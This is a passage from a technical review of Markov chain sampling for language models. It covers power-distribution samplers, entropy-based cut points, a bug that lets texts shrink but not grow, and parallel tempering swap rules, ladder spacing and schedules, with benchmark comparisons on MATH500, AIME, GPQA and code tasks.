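| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
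| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

The chain beats ordinary sampling in every case, but a large part of the improvement comes from token temperature alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lowering the token temperature adds 19.4 points and the chain adds another 5.8. Across the nine rows, the chain gains between 1.5 and 14.7 points over token temperature alone. Its largest lead over GRPO, with Phi on HumanEval, is partly due to GRPO training making Phi worse at programming.

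Using two revision steps per block instead of none raised accuracy on MATH500 by 3 to 4 points. Going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points, and steps beyond ten made little difference. A plateau in accuracy is weak evidence of convergence, since accuracy can also level off in a chain that never leaves its first strategy.

A revision step in the k-th block regenerates half the text so far on average, or kB/2 tokens for block size B. With N steps per block, a text of T tokens therefore requires generating about NT²/(4B) tokens. For Karan and Du's average answer of 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation requires. For an answer that fills the 3,072-token limit, it would be 40 times as many.

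### Where to cut

Two papers from 2026 try to use these steps better by cutting the text where the model is uncertain. Both measure uncertainty by the entropy h of the next-token distribution, which is high when several tokens are plausible. The model already outputs the probabilities needed to compute h.

Zhou and colleagues look for positions where the entropy has just risen, because it often stays high for several tokens after a decision. They cut at position m with probability

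λ(m) ∝ max(0, h_m − h_{m−1})^γ, with γ = 4.

The acceptance ratio then needs the factor λ(m; x′)/λ(m; x), because the probability of cutting at m may differ between the new text x′ and the old text x. The entropy jump at m depends only on the part of the text that is kept, so it cancels, and the factor equals the sum of all powered jumps in the old text divided by the same sum in the new one. A rewrite that introduces many new decision points is therefore less likely to be accepted. The rule also never cuts where the entropy does not rise. Adding a small constant to the weight of each position guarantees that the chain can reach every text.

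To test whether entropy jumps mark real decisions, they took one answer to each MATH500 problem, picked five positions with large jumps and five with very small ones, and generated 16 new endings from each. The ratio of distinct final answers to endings was 0.63 for large jumps and 0.47 for small ones. Large jumps are better places to cut, but the answer often changed after small jumps too.

They also prove a result for an idealised tree of texts in which every path is about equally probable and entropy rises only at the branches. With k decisions per text, the chain that cuts at entropy jumps needs on the order of k steps to mix. A chain that cuts uniformly needs at least on the order of T/b steps, where T is the length of the text and b is the position of the first decision. With five decisions, the first at token 12 of 600, these figures are 5 and 50, up to constant factors. The bounds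 differ because cutting at entropy jumps reopens the first decision with probability 1/k, while cutting uniformly reopens it with probability b/T. The proof assumes that the proposal stays within a fixed factor of the target over whole endings, so it does not address the low acceptance rates of long rewrites.

In their experiments, the new cuts scored higher than uniform ones for all five models and all four benchmarks, though often by less than a point. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, from 73.1 to 79.0 per cent. They tested six combinations of model and benchmark for significance, and only that gain and the one for Qwen3-8B-Base on HumanEval were significant. In the runs used for the tests, uniform cuts did slightly better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval. They also repeated Karan and Du's comparison with eight runs per question, and on GPQA the uniform chain no longer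 beat token temperature for either Qwen2.5 model.

Guo and colleagues aim mainly for speed. Their sampler revises a block only if the entropy exceeds a threshold somewhere in it. It cuts near high-entropy tokens and generates five candidate endings per step. It leaves out the factor for the cut probabilities, so it only approximates the power distribution. When Guo and colleagues restored the factor in a version with one candidate per step, log R changed by less than 0.1 in two thirds of the steps. But in 1.4 per cent of accepted moves, the sampler could not have made the reverse cut, so the exact rule would have rejected them.

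Over eight runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, uniform cuts scored 72.1 per cent on MATH500. At the recommended thresholds, the new sampler scored 74.4 to 74.6 per cent when it could cut anywhere, and was 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as uniform cuts. When it cut only within the latest block, it scored 73.0 to 73.8 per cent and was 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast. On HumanEval and GPQA, the accuracy gains at these thresholds were not significant, but the block version ran about 5 to 10 times as fast. At the highest threshold, which skipped the most blocks, the block version's accuracy on MATH500 dropped to 69.8 per cent.

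The faster version never changes a block once it is complete, so it can misjudge how common each strategy is. Even with unlimited steps, it would sharpen each block given the earlier ones, whereas the power distribution sharpens the text as a whole. With single-token blocks, this is the same as token temperature, which can get the shares of the strategies badly wrong.

Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between the block version and the uniform chain in the average log-probability of their texts. This comparison can miss a shift between two strategies whose texts are about equally probable. The version that cuts anywhere produced significantly more probable texts than the uniform chain, which Guo and colleagues regard as beneficial. But the uniform chain may itself not have converged, so the difference could mean either that the sampler comes closer to the target or that its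 approximations distort the distribution it samples from.

### Harder problems and longer answers

In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reported results that cast doubt on the value of Karan and Du's sampler for harder problems. The test used Qwen3-4B-Base with β = 4, 16 blocks, ten steps per block and a limit of 8,192 tokens. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 in AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the sampler and ordinary sampling both solved 10.00 per cent, averaged over eight runs. Always taking the most probable next token solved 11.11 per cent.

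On the 30 problems from 2025, the chain got 33 of 240 answers right, compared with 23 for ordinary sampling, but always taking the most probable token did about as well as the chain. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the chain scored 16.67 per cent on the 2024 problems and ordinary sampling scored 20.00 per cent. The two were nearly equal on the 2025 problems.

The chain's AIME answers also had more obvious defects. The share without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. One possible reason is the acceptance ratio. In a repetitive passage, the next token is nearly certain, so Z stays close to 1. The sampler therefore readily accepts an ending that falls into a loop and seldom accepts one that leaves it. A loop that continues to the token limit leaves no room for an answer. The paper did not test this explanation.

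The setup made it harder for the chain to show a gain. The "ordinary sampling" baseline already used a token temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least probable tokens, so it was sharper than the model itself. If the 16 blocks divide the limit evenly, each has 512 tokens, and ten steps have to revise 2.7 times as many new tokens as in Karan and Du's experiments. The failure could therefore come from too few steps as well as from the target.

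The same paper did find gains of 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH-500 with three base models. But with Qwen3-4B-Base, the chain solved only 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. The gain came mainly from solving the same problems more reliably. By contrast, Karan and Du had found that repeated runs of the chain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least as many MATH-500 problems as the base model did.

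Choosing the cuts more carefully did not help on AIME. In one variant, a classifier restricted the rewriting to positions where it predicted that the base model would differ most from a version trained with reinforcement learning. This variant solved 9.84 per cent of the 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, about the same as ordinary sampling, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30.0 to 24.2 per cent. The AIME results of Zhou and colleagues do not establish a gain over token temperature either, although they look more favourable. In their significance test on the 2026 problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, entropy cuts scored 8.7 per cent and token temperature 7.5 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

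### Texts that can shrink but not grow

Theodoropoulos and colleagues found an error in how earlier implementations handle the end of a text. These implementations generate new tokens only up to the text's current length when revising it. If a revision ends early, the text becomes shorter and later revisions cannot lengthen it. The exact Metropolis-Hastings rule would reject every shortening because the reverse move has probability zero, but the implementations can accept one because they compare scores only up to the end of the new text.

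Their example uses the two-token model from the previous section, with a for the ordinary token and e for the end marker. At β = 2, the text e has a share of 2/3, and ae and aa have 1/6 each. A correct sampler that starts from ae works as follows:

- From a two-token text, it restarts at the first position with probability 1/2 and draws e with probability 1/2. The ratio is 2, so it always accepts. The text therefore shrinks with probability 1/4 per step.
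- From e, it restarts at the first position with probability 1/2 and draws a with probability 1/2, followed by a second token. The ratio is 1/2, so the text grows with probability 1/8 per step.

Shrinking and growing balance when e has a share of 2/3, which is its share in the target. The error, measured as the largest difference between the chain's and the target's probabilities for any set of texts, is (2/3) · (5/8)^N after N steps. It is below 1 per cent after ten steps.

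The faulty sampler can also shrink the text, but once the text has one token, every revision draws only one token. It ends up with e half the time and with an unfinished a the other half, although the target gives an unfinished a no probability. The error falls to about 0.29 after four steps and then rises towards 1/2, so a test of only a few steps could make the sampler appear to be converging.

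The repair is to give every state a fixed length of T positions, with padding after the text's end marker. A restart at or before the end marker may write up to position T, whatever the current text's length, and a restart in the padding changes nothing. A move and its reverse then both have positive probability, and the usual ratio is correct again.

The repair wastes some steps. With a 600-token answer in a 3,072-token frame, about 80 per cent of restarts leave the text unchanged. These steps take almost no computation, but the run needs more steps in total. One could instead draw the restart position from within the current length ℓ and still let the new ending run to the limit. The acceptance ratio would then need the factor ℓ/ℓ′, where ℓ′ is the new length, for the same reason that entropy-based cuts need a correction factor.

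It is unclear how much the error affected published results. Karan and Du's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling, so they did not collapse to short texts. But the average length under the exact target is unknown.

Adding more chains does not remove the error, because swapping texts between chains does not make any text longer. Theodoropoulos and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error for a whole ladder, assuming that the chains keep accepting shortenings at some minimum rate. If texts above a certain length hold 20 per cent of the probability on each of four rungs, the combined error of the four chains eventually stays at or above 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent.

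## Swapping between temperatures: acceptance, spacing and schedule

In parallel tempering, swaps move texts from the hot chains to the cold one, so the cold chain does not have to cross the improbable regions between modes itself.

### One round of the algorithm

Number the rungs from 1, the hottest, to K, the coldest. Each rung has its own exponent, with β₁ < β₂ < … < β_K, and its own text. A round has two steps:

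1. Every chain makes one or more local moves under its own exponent.
2. The sampler proposes swaps between neighbouring rungs and accepts or rejects each one by a Metropolis rule.

The samples are the texts that appear on the target's rung over many rounds. The user has to choose this rung before the run, because picking the most probable text across all rungs at the end would not sample from the target distribution.

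Theodoropoulos and colleagues build the texts in blocks, as Karan and Du do, and run several rounds after adding each block. Each round makes one local move per rung and one pass through all neighbouring pairs. They prove that rounds run on full-length texts converge to the target, but the guaranteed speed is far too low to be useful. With 4 rungs and 3,072 positions, the guaranteed reduction in error per round is at most about one part in 10¹⁴.

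### The swap rule

The target of the whole ladder is a joint distribution over all K texts, in which each text independently follows its own rung's distribution:

Π(x₁, …, x_K) = π₁(x₁) · π₂(x₂) · … · π_K(x_K).

A swap is a Metropolis-Hastings move on this joint distribution. Swapping twice restores the original arrangement, so the proposal is symmetric and the q terms drop out. Let x_h be the text on the hotter rung and x_c the text on the colder one. The other rungs keep their texts, so their factors cancel too, which leaves

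R = π_h(x_c) π_c(x_h) / (π_h(x_h) π_c(x_c)).

For power distributions, π_h(x) = p(x)^β_h / Z_h and π_c(x) = p(x)^β_c / Z_c. The unknown constants Z_h and Z_c each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel. Collecting the powers of p gives

log R = (β_c − β_h) · (log p(x_h) − log p(x_c)),

and the sampler accepts the swap with probability min(1, R).

Suppose the cold rung has β = 4 and holds a text with log-probability −30, while the hot rung has β = 2 and holds one with log-probability −33. Then log R = 2 × (−3) = −6, and the sampler accepts the swap with probability e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. If the hot rung had β = 3.5, log R would be −1.5 and the acceptance probability about 0.22. If the hot text had log-probability −28, it would be more probable than the cold text, and the sampler would always accept the swap.

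The sampler sometimes accepts a swap that gives the cold rung a less probable text, because such swaps keep each rung's distribution correct. If it accepted only favourable swaps, the cold rung would collect too many highly probable texts.

The rule uses only the two stored log-probabilities, so a swap requires no new calls to the model. The stored values must be the model's own log-probabilities, not those of the token-tempered proposal. Theodoropoulos and colleagues also store, for every token, the sum of p(v | text so far)^β over the vocabulary at every rung's exponent, because a text that moves to a new rung needs these sums for its next local move. Alternatively, the chains can keep their texts and exchange exponents, as *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* (Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2019) recommends when the chains run on separate machines.

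If the ladder tempers only a reward r, the model's probability also cancels, so log R = (β_c − β_h) · (r(x_h) − r(x_c)).

### Why neighbouring rungs must overlap

The cold rung usually holds the more probable text, so most proposed swaps have R below 1. How often the sampler accepts them depends on the gap between the exponents and on how much log p varies among the texts of each rung. Theodoropoulos and colleagues combine the two in a single distance. If σ(β) is the standard deviation of log p among texts drawn at exponent β, the distance d between two rungs is the integral of σ(β) from β_h to β_c. If log R is also normally distributed, the average acceptance rate is

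2Φ(−d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At a distance of 1 the rate is about 48 per cent, at 2 it is 16 per cent and at 4 it is 0.5 per cent. A ladder with one very wide gap therefore splits into two groups of chains that hardly ever exchange texts.

Longer texts need more rungs to keep the same acceptance rate. If the tokens contribute roughly independent amounts to log p, the standard deviation of log p grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long needs twice as many gaps between rungs.

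### Equal ratios and equal acceptance

A common choice is the geometric ladder, in which every exponent is the same multiple of the one before:

β_k = β₁ · (β_K / β₁)^((k−1)/(K−1)).

This spacing is right if σ(β) is proportional to 1/β. The distance between two rungs then depends only on the ratio of their exponents, so equal ratios give equal acceptance rates. Physicists call this condition constant heat capacity. If σ(β) is the same at every exponent, the exponents should instead be evenly spaced.

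Equal acceptance rates are desirable because a text has to pass every gap to cross the ladder. If a pair of rungs accepts a proportion a of its proposed swaps, there are on average (1−a)/a rejections for every accepted swap. Two gaps with 40 per cent acceptance therefore average 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 rejections. Gaps with 70 and 10 per cent give 0.4 + 9 = 9.4, although the average acceptance rate is the same. Syed and colleagues show that if the ends of the ladder are fixed and the gaps are small, the sum of the rejection rates stays roughly constant when the rungs between them move. Under that constraint, equal rates minimise the total number of rejections.

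Real targets can strongly violate the assumption behind the geometric ladder. In the earlier example of one text with probability 0.001 and a billion others that share the rest, the single text comes to hold most of the probability between β = 1 and β = 2. A geometric ladder with exponents 1, 1.59, 2.52 and 4 would have equilibrium acceptance rates of about 23, 77 and 100 per cent, so its two coldest rungs have almost the same distribution. Placing the rungs at 1, 1.45, 1.55 and 4 would give a rate of about 67 per cent between each neighbouring pair.

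*Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (Gallegos-Herrada, Leos-Barajas and Rosenthal, 2026) surveys other ways to choose the exponents. One method measures where replicas move slowly along the ladder and places more exponents there. Another spaces the exponents equally, which worked well for sparse spin glasses.

### Tuning the ladder from a pilot run

The acceptance rates from a short trial run are enough to improve the spacing. The procedure of Syed and colleagues is as follows:

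1. Choose the two end exponents and any increasing set of exponents between them.
2. Run the sampler and, in every round, compute the swap acceptance probability for every neighbouring pair, including pairs that are not due for a swap.
3. Average one minus this probability for each pair to get its rejection rate.
4. Add up the rejection rates from the hot end, which gives a cumulative total at each exponent.
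5. Draw a smooth increasing curve through these totals and place the new rungs where it rises by equal amounts.
6. Repeat with twice as many rounds, and discard the samples from the tuning phase at the end.

The table applies this to a hypothetical model in which σ(β) = 3/β, with straight lines in place of the smooth curve. The acceptance rates come from the normal approximation.

| Ladder | Exponents | Acceptance at the three gaps |
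|---|---|---|
| Equal differences | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 14%, 39%, 54% |
| After one adjustment | 1, 1.75, 2.70, 4 | 24%, 36%, 40% |
| After two adjustments | 1, 1.65, 2.59, 4 | 29%, 34%, 36% |
| Equal ratios | 1, 1.59, 2.52, 4 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

For the first adjustment, the rejection rates are 0.86, 0.61 and 0.46, which total 1.93. The new rungs go where the cumulative total reaches one third and two thirds of 1.93, at exponents of 1.75 and 2.70. Syed and colleagues tested the procedure on 16 statistical and physical models, and the acceptance rates became nearly equal within ten repetitions on every model.

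A pilot run measures only the regions it has visited. In the example with the billion texts, every chain at first holds one of the equally probable texts, so the sampler accepts every swap. Until the hot chain draws the single probable text, the measured rates give no reason to put rungs near 1.5.

### Ladders used for language models

Theodoropoulos and colleagues start from a geometric ladder and adjust the inner exponents until the measured acceptance rates are roughly equal. Their ladders are short. For Qwen3 models, they use exponents of 2.35, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 on MATH500, and 1.15, 1.3 and 1.5 on GPQA. The widest Qwen3 ladder, used for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, has six rungs from 2 to 4. None of these ladders includes the model itself at β = 1, so no chain can draw exact independent samples.

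Acceptance rates averaged over each ladder ranged from 19 to 37 per cent for the two Qwen3 models and from 35 to 58 per cent for four older models. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500 the average was 20 per cent, even though neighbouring exponents differ by only 0.15 or 0.2. If the normal approximation holds, log p has a standard deviation σ(β) of about 10 among answers to the same problem. A ladder that reached down to β = 1 with the same acceptance rate would need about 12 rungs if σ(β) is constant and about 17 if it is proportional to 1/β. These estimates are rough because the chains may not have been in equilibrium, but they suggest why the ladders stop so far above β = 1, the model's own distribution.

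### Random, alternating and ordered swaps

The sampler can try several swaps at the same time as long as no rung is in more than one of them. With five rungs, it can try the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or 2–3 and 4–5. A random schedule picks one of these two sets at random in each round, with equal probability. An alternating schedule, also called deterministic even-odd, uses them in turn.

The swap schedule has a large effect on how replicas travel. Under the random schedule, a replica that has just moved up is equally likely to be offered a move up or down next, so it follows a random walk and takes on the order of K² rounds to cross a ladder of K rungs. Under the alternating schedule, a replica that has just moved up is offered another move up in the next round, and it reverses direction only after a rejection or at the end of the ladder. If the sampler accepted every swap, each replica would move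 steadily from one end to the other and back, which Syed and colleagues compare to a conveyor belt.

Papers name the schedules differently. Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues use "stochastic even-odd" for a schedule that tries a single randomly chosen pair per round, whereas Syed and colleagues use it for one that chooses between the two sets by coin toss.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues use an ordered sweep instead. In each round, they try the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and so on up to the coldest rung, making each accepted swap before trying the next pair. A text can therefore climb several rungs in one round.

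Any of these schedules leaves the joint distribution unchanged, because every swap does. They differ in the time a replica takes for a round trip from one end of the ladder to the other and back. Let E be the sum of (1−a)/a over all gaps. If the acceptance decisions are independent of each other, the expected number of rounds for a given replica is

- random: 2K (K − 1 + E);
- alternating: 2K (1 + E);
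- ordered sweep: K (1 + E).

With four temperatures and 40 per cent of swaps accepted between each neighbouring pair, E = 3 × 0.6/0.4 = 4.5. A round trip takes 8 × 7.5 = 60 rounds with random swaps, 8 × 5.5 = 44 with alternating swaps and 4 × 5.5 = 22 with ordered sweeps.

Both schedules try 66 swaps per round trip, but the ordered sweep tries three per round and the alternating schedule 1.5 on average, so the ordered sweep needs only half as many rounds of local moves. Those moves take nearly all the time when the chains have to generate text. However, the ordered sweep has to try its swaps one after another. Theodoropoulos and colleagues calculate that alternating swaps become faster once a round with an ordered sweep takes more than twice as long as an alternating round, which eventually happens as the number of rungs grows.

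The formula for ordered sweeps is probably less reliable than the other two. It treats successive swap decisions as independent, but a text that climbs several rungs in one sweep undergoes no local moves on the way, so its log-probability is the same at every gap.

The language-model chains had little time to communicate. The Qwen3-8B run on MATH500 has two blocks of ten rounds each. At 20 per cent acceptance, the same formulas give an average of 25 sweeps for a replica to get from the hottest rung to the coldest, and 52 for a round trip. Some replicas will get from hottest to coldest in 20 rounds, but a typical run ends before a given replica has completed a round trip.

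### The communication barrier

Adding rungs raises the acceptance rate at each gap but also lengthens the ladder. Syed and colleagues quantify this trade-off with the communication barrier Λ. For power distributions, the rate at which rejections build up at exponent β is

λ(β) = ½ · average of |log p(x) − log p(x′)|,

where x and x′ are independent texts drawn at that exponent. Λ is the integral of λ(β) from the hottest rung to the coldest. When neighbouring rungs are close together, the rejection rates at all gaps add up to approximately Λ, however many rungs there are.

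The round-trip rate counts the round trips of all replicas per round. *Parallel Tempering on Optimized Paths* (2021) describes it as a measure of communication alone, separate from how well the local moves work. As the number of rungs grows, the rate for alternating swaps approaches

1 / (2 + 2Λ),

while the rate for random swaps falls to zero. The table shows how the schedules compare if the rejection rates always add up to 1.8.

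| Rungs | Acceptance per gap | Random | Alternating | Ordered sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 67 | 91 | 182 |
| 7 | 70% | 58 | 140 | 280 |
| 19 | 90% | 25 | 167 | 333 |
| Limit of many rungs | 100% | 0 | 179 | 357 |

(Expected round trips per 1,000 rounds, over all replicas.)

Going from 4 to 7 rungs helps the alternating schedule a lot, but adding another 12 helps little. Syed and colleagues therefore recommend about 2Λ + 1 rungs, which gives an acceptance rate of about 50 per cent. Any remaining processors are better used for a second, separate ladder. For the hypothetical model with σ(β) = 3/β and exponents from 1 to 4, Λ is about 2.3, so this rule gives six rungs.

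The older advice is to aim for a swap acceptance rate of 20 to 40 per cent, and Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues cite an optimum of 23.4 per cent under strong conditions on the target distribution. That optimum assumes random swaps, which lose more efficiency than alternating swaps when temperatures are added. *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) also recommends 20 to 40 per cent when there are only a few chains, because alternating swaps are better only when there are enough chains.

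For alternating swaps, the barrier Λ limits the rate of round trips to 1/(2 + 2Λ) per round, however the rungs are spaced. Estimates of Λ by Syed and colleagues range from 0.4 for a small discrete distribution to 88 for a family tree of breast cancer cells. At 88, even an unlimited number of rungs would give only one round trip per 178 rounds. Under simplifying assumptions, Λ grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and depends little on the number of modes. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) also uses Λ to compare samplers, because fresh samples reach the target more often when Λ is lower.

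These results assume that each text's log-probability after the local moves is independent of its value before them. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that this is false in practice, but argue that it is a much weaker assumption than that the local moves mix between modes. Two modes can have the same range of log-probabilities, and a chain that never leaves one of them can still refresh its log-probability quickly. In their experiments, the estimates of λ(β) were reliable even with far too few local moves for the assumption to hold. The actual round-trip rate was lower than predicted, but more local moves or more rungs reduced the difference.

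The argument fails when the modes differ in log-probability. In the example with the billion texts, Λ is only about 1, which predicts up to one round trip every four rounds. But a chain near β = 1.5 can refresh its log-probability only by jumping between the single text and the others, and the local moves cannot make that jump.

Chains over texts violate the assumption in a more ordinary way, because a rejected rewrite leaves the log-probability unchanged. Making several local moves between swaps would help. Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues cite an argument that the best number of local moves grows with the square root of the dimension in some settings.

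### Memory and time per replica

Each additional replica needs memory for its own text and for the model's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token so that the model can continue a text without reprocessing it from the beginning. Theodoropoulos and colleagues measured the cost per problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks.

| Model | Chains | Peak cache memory | Time for local moves | Time for swaps |
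|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.86 GiB | 36.1 s | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3.21 GiB | 37.2 s | 0.037 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 3.06 GiB | 43.8 s | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 7.56 GiB | 75.4 s | 0.08 s |

Each extra replica added about 0.8 GiB of memory for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 GiB for Qwen3.5-9B. It added negligible time for Qwen3-8B, but about 16 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B. The chains run as one batch, so more replicas take little extra time while the processor has spare capacity. But the number of generated tokens grows in proportion to the number of chains, so if many problems already fill the processor, four chains should take about four times as long as one.

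Syed and colleagues measure time in rounds and assume one processor per chain, so extra rungs don't make a round longer. Their recommendation of 2Λ + 1 rungs comes from a different calculation, which divides a fixed number of processors among several ladders. That calculation counts the computing used by every chain, so it also suits a single processor that is already fully occupied.

### Learned maps between rungs

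An ordinary swap proposes exchanging the states at two temperatures unchanged. If the two distributions hardly overlap, a state may fit poorly at its new temperature even though a small change would make it suitable. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (Zhang, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) transforms both states before exchanging them. A learned map moves the hot state towards the colder distribution, and its inverse moves the cold state towards the hotter one.

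For a map T from the hot rung to the cold one, define the weight

w(x) = π_c(T(x)) · |det J(x)| / π_h(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of T, and its determinant measures how much the map stretches or compresses space around x. The sampler accepts the transformed swap with probability min(1, w(x_h) / w(T⁻¹(x_c))). Unknown constants cancel as before, and if T leaves every state unchanged, this is the ordinary swap rule.

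For example, the hot distribution might be normal with standard deviation 10 and the cold one normal with standard deviation 1, both centred on zero. An ordinary swap would propose values such as 12 or −7 for the cold chain, and the sampler would nearly always reject them. Dividing the hot state by 10 and multiplying the cold one by 10 makes w constant, so the sampler accepts every swap.

Zhang and colleagues also use maps made of several random steps, with a weight that compares the probabilities of the steps in both directions. A badly trained map lowers the acceptance rate but does not change the target distribution. They demonstrated this on a small system of particles, where the learned maps gave inaccurate samples when used alone, and one type gave the wrong probabilities to two of the modes. The proportions were right when the same maps were used inside the swaps.

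The main comparison ran for 100,000 rounds on a mixture of 40 normal distributions in ten dimensions. With six chains, ordinary parallel tempering completed 17 round trips, while the best learned version completed 1,743. With 30 chains, they completed 1,888 and 6,231. The best learned version exceeded the limit of about 5,350 for ordinary swaps with any number of chains, because the learned maps lower the barrier from 8.3 to 4.8.

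The extra work in each swap offsets much of this gain when there are many chains. Per evaluation of the target, the same version was 34 times as efficient as ordinary tempering with six chains, but only 10 per cent more efficient with 30. On alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms, it completed about three times as many round trips as ordinary tempering, but only 5 per cent more per evaluation. A version with fewer steps per swap completed 2.3 times as many per evaluation. The per-evaluation figures leave out the computation needed to train and run the neural network, so the real advantage is smaller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may not make up for this computation when ordinary tempering already has plenty of chains.

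All of these maps act on continuous variables, and a text cannot be stretched or shifted by a small amount. But the general rule only requires steps whose probabilities can be computed in both directions, so a language model could rewrite part of a text during a swap. The swaps that He and colleagues use between prefixes of different lengths already work in a similar way.

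## What replica exchange has achieved on language and diffusion models

Most experiments with replica exchange on language and diffusion models measure task accuracy or reward, not whether the sampler returns each behaviour as often as the target does. Suppose 60 per cent of the target's answers are code and 40 per cent are prose, and that the code is right 90 per cent of the time and the prose 60 per cent. A correct sampler scores 78 per cent, but a sampler that gets stuck and returns only code scores 90 per cent.

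### A ladder of exponents on reasoning problems

Theodoropoulos and colleagues ran the broadest tests on language models, using a method they call Parallel Power Tempering. The models they tested have 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, and the ladders for the Qwen3 models have three to six rungs. For each problem, the sampler returns the text on the coldest rung. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

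| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Token temperature | Karan and Du's chain | GRPO | Parallel tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.9% | 84.6% | 82.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| GPQA | 55.8% | 54.5% | 57.6% | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| HumanEval | 84.9% | 87.2% | 90.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 72.7% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.1% | 48.4% | 53.5% | 54.1% | 58.4% |

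With Qwen3-4B, parallel tempering also came first on all six benchmarks, beating the next best method by 0.2 to 5.0 points. On four older models, it was best or tied for best in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one of the other two, Qwen2.5 solved only 9.3 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems with parallel tempering, compared with 15.1 per cent with a lower token temperature alone.

These scores are averages over five runs. The exponents, block sizes and numbers of steps differ between benchmarks. If Theodoropoulos and colleagues chose these settings using results on the same problems, the scores are somewhat too high, although they also tuned two of the competing samplers.

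Part of the lead over Karan and Du's chain comes from fixing an error in their code rather than from swaps. The comparison uses the original code, in which texts can shrink but not grow. On MATH500, fixing this error in a single chain raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 82.2 to 85.3 per cent, and the full method reached 88.0 per cent. The fix therefore accounts for 3.1 of the 5.8 points gained with Qwen3-8B, and for 1.0 of the 2.5 points gained with Qwen3-4B.

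### Equal computing and no swaps

A fair test has to give the alternatives as much computing as the whole ladder. Theodoropoulos and colleagues made three such comparisons:

- One chain runs for more steps, until it has generated at least about as many tokens as the whole ladder.
- A ladder runs with the same exponents and steps but without swaps.
- Best-of-N draws independent answers from the model until the budget runs out, then returns the one with the highest probability.

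| Model and benchmark | Parallel tempering | One longer chain | No swaps, coldest rung | No swaps, most probable text | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 86.0% | 84.8% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 53.6% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 78.3% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 75.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 57.9% | 56.0% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 88.0% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
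| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 60.1% | 59.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 78.3% | 75.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 58.4% | 54.9% | – | – | – |

On AIME with Qwen3-8B, the single chain generated 215,000 tokens per problem, compared with 151,000 for the ladder. The extra steps helped little, raising the repaired chain's accuracy on MATH500 from 85.3 to 85.6 per cent.

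The two columns without swaps use different rules for choosing the answer. The paper's main comparison uses the most probable text from any rung of the ladder without swaps, but the coldest rung's text from the ladder with swaps, so it mixes the effect of swapping with the effect of the selection rule. An appendix also gives results for the coldest rung without swaps, which is the cleaner control because both samplers then have the same target. Compared with that control, swaps add 0.7 to 4.0 points.

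The AIME results for Qwen3-8B are weak evidence on whether swaps help. The two years together have 60 problems, so the difference between 78.3 and 76.7 per cent is one problem per run. Parallel tempering's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across five runs. If the unswapped ladder also ran five times and varied as much, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 × √(2/5), or 1.6 points, which is as large as the difference. The MATH500 evidence is stronger because the difference is 3.1 points, or about 15 problems, and the standard deviation between runs is only 0.6 points.

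### How much depends on the ladder and the swap schedule

The ordered sweeps described in the previous section matter a great deal. When Theodoropoulos and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B runs with alternating swaps instead, keeping all other settings the same, the scores fell to 85.9 per cent on MATH500, 57.1 on GPQA, 75.7 on AIME and 55.3 on LiveCodeBench.

Those numbers are close to the single longer chain's scores of 85.6, 59.1, 75.3 and 54.9 per cent. The pattern is the same for Qwen3-4B. The ladder therefore loses almost all its advantage over one chain under a schedule that is standard in the rest of the field. One explanation is that the runs are too short for a schedule half as fast to deliver many useful texts to the cold rung. The experimenters may also have tuned the settings for ordered sweeps.

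Another experiment compared ways of spacing five rungs on MATH500 and HumanEval. Random spacing and equal differences between exponents helped little, and random spacing lowered accuracy on HumanEval. Equal ratios between exponents improved accuracy on both benchmarks, and spacing the rungs to equalise acceptance rates did best.

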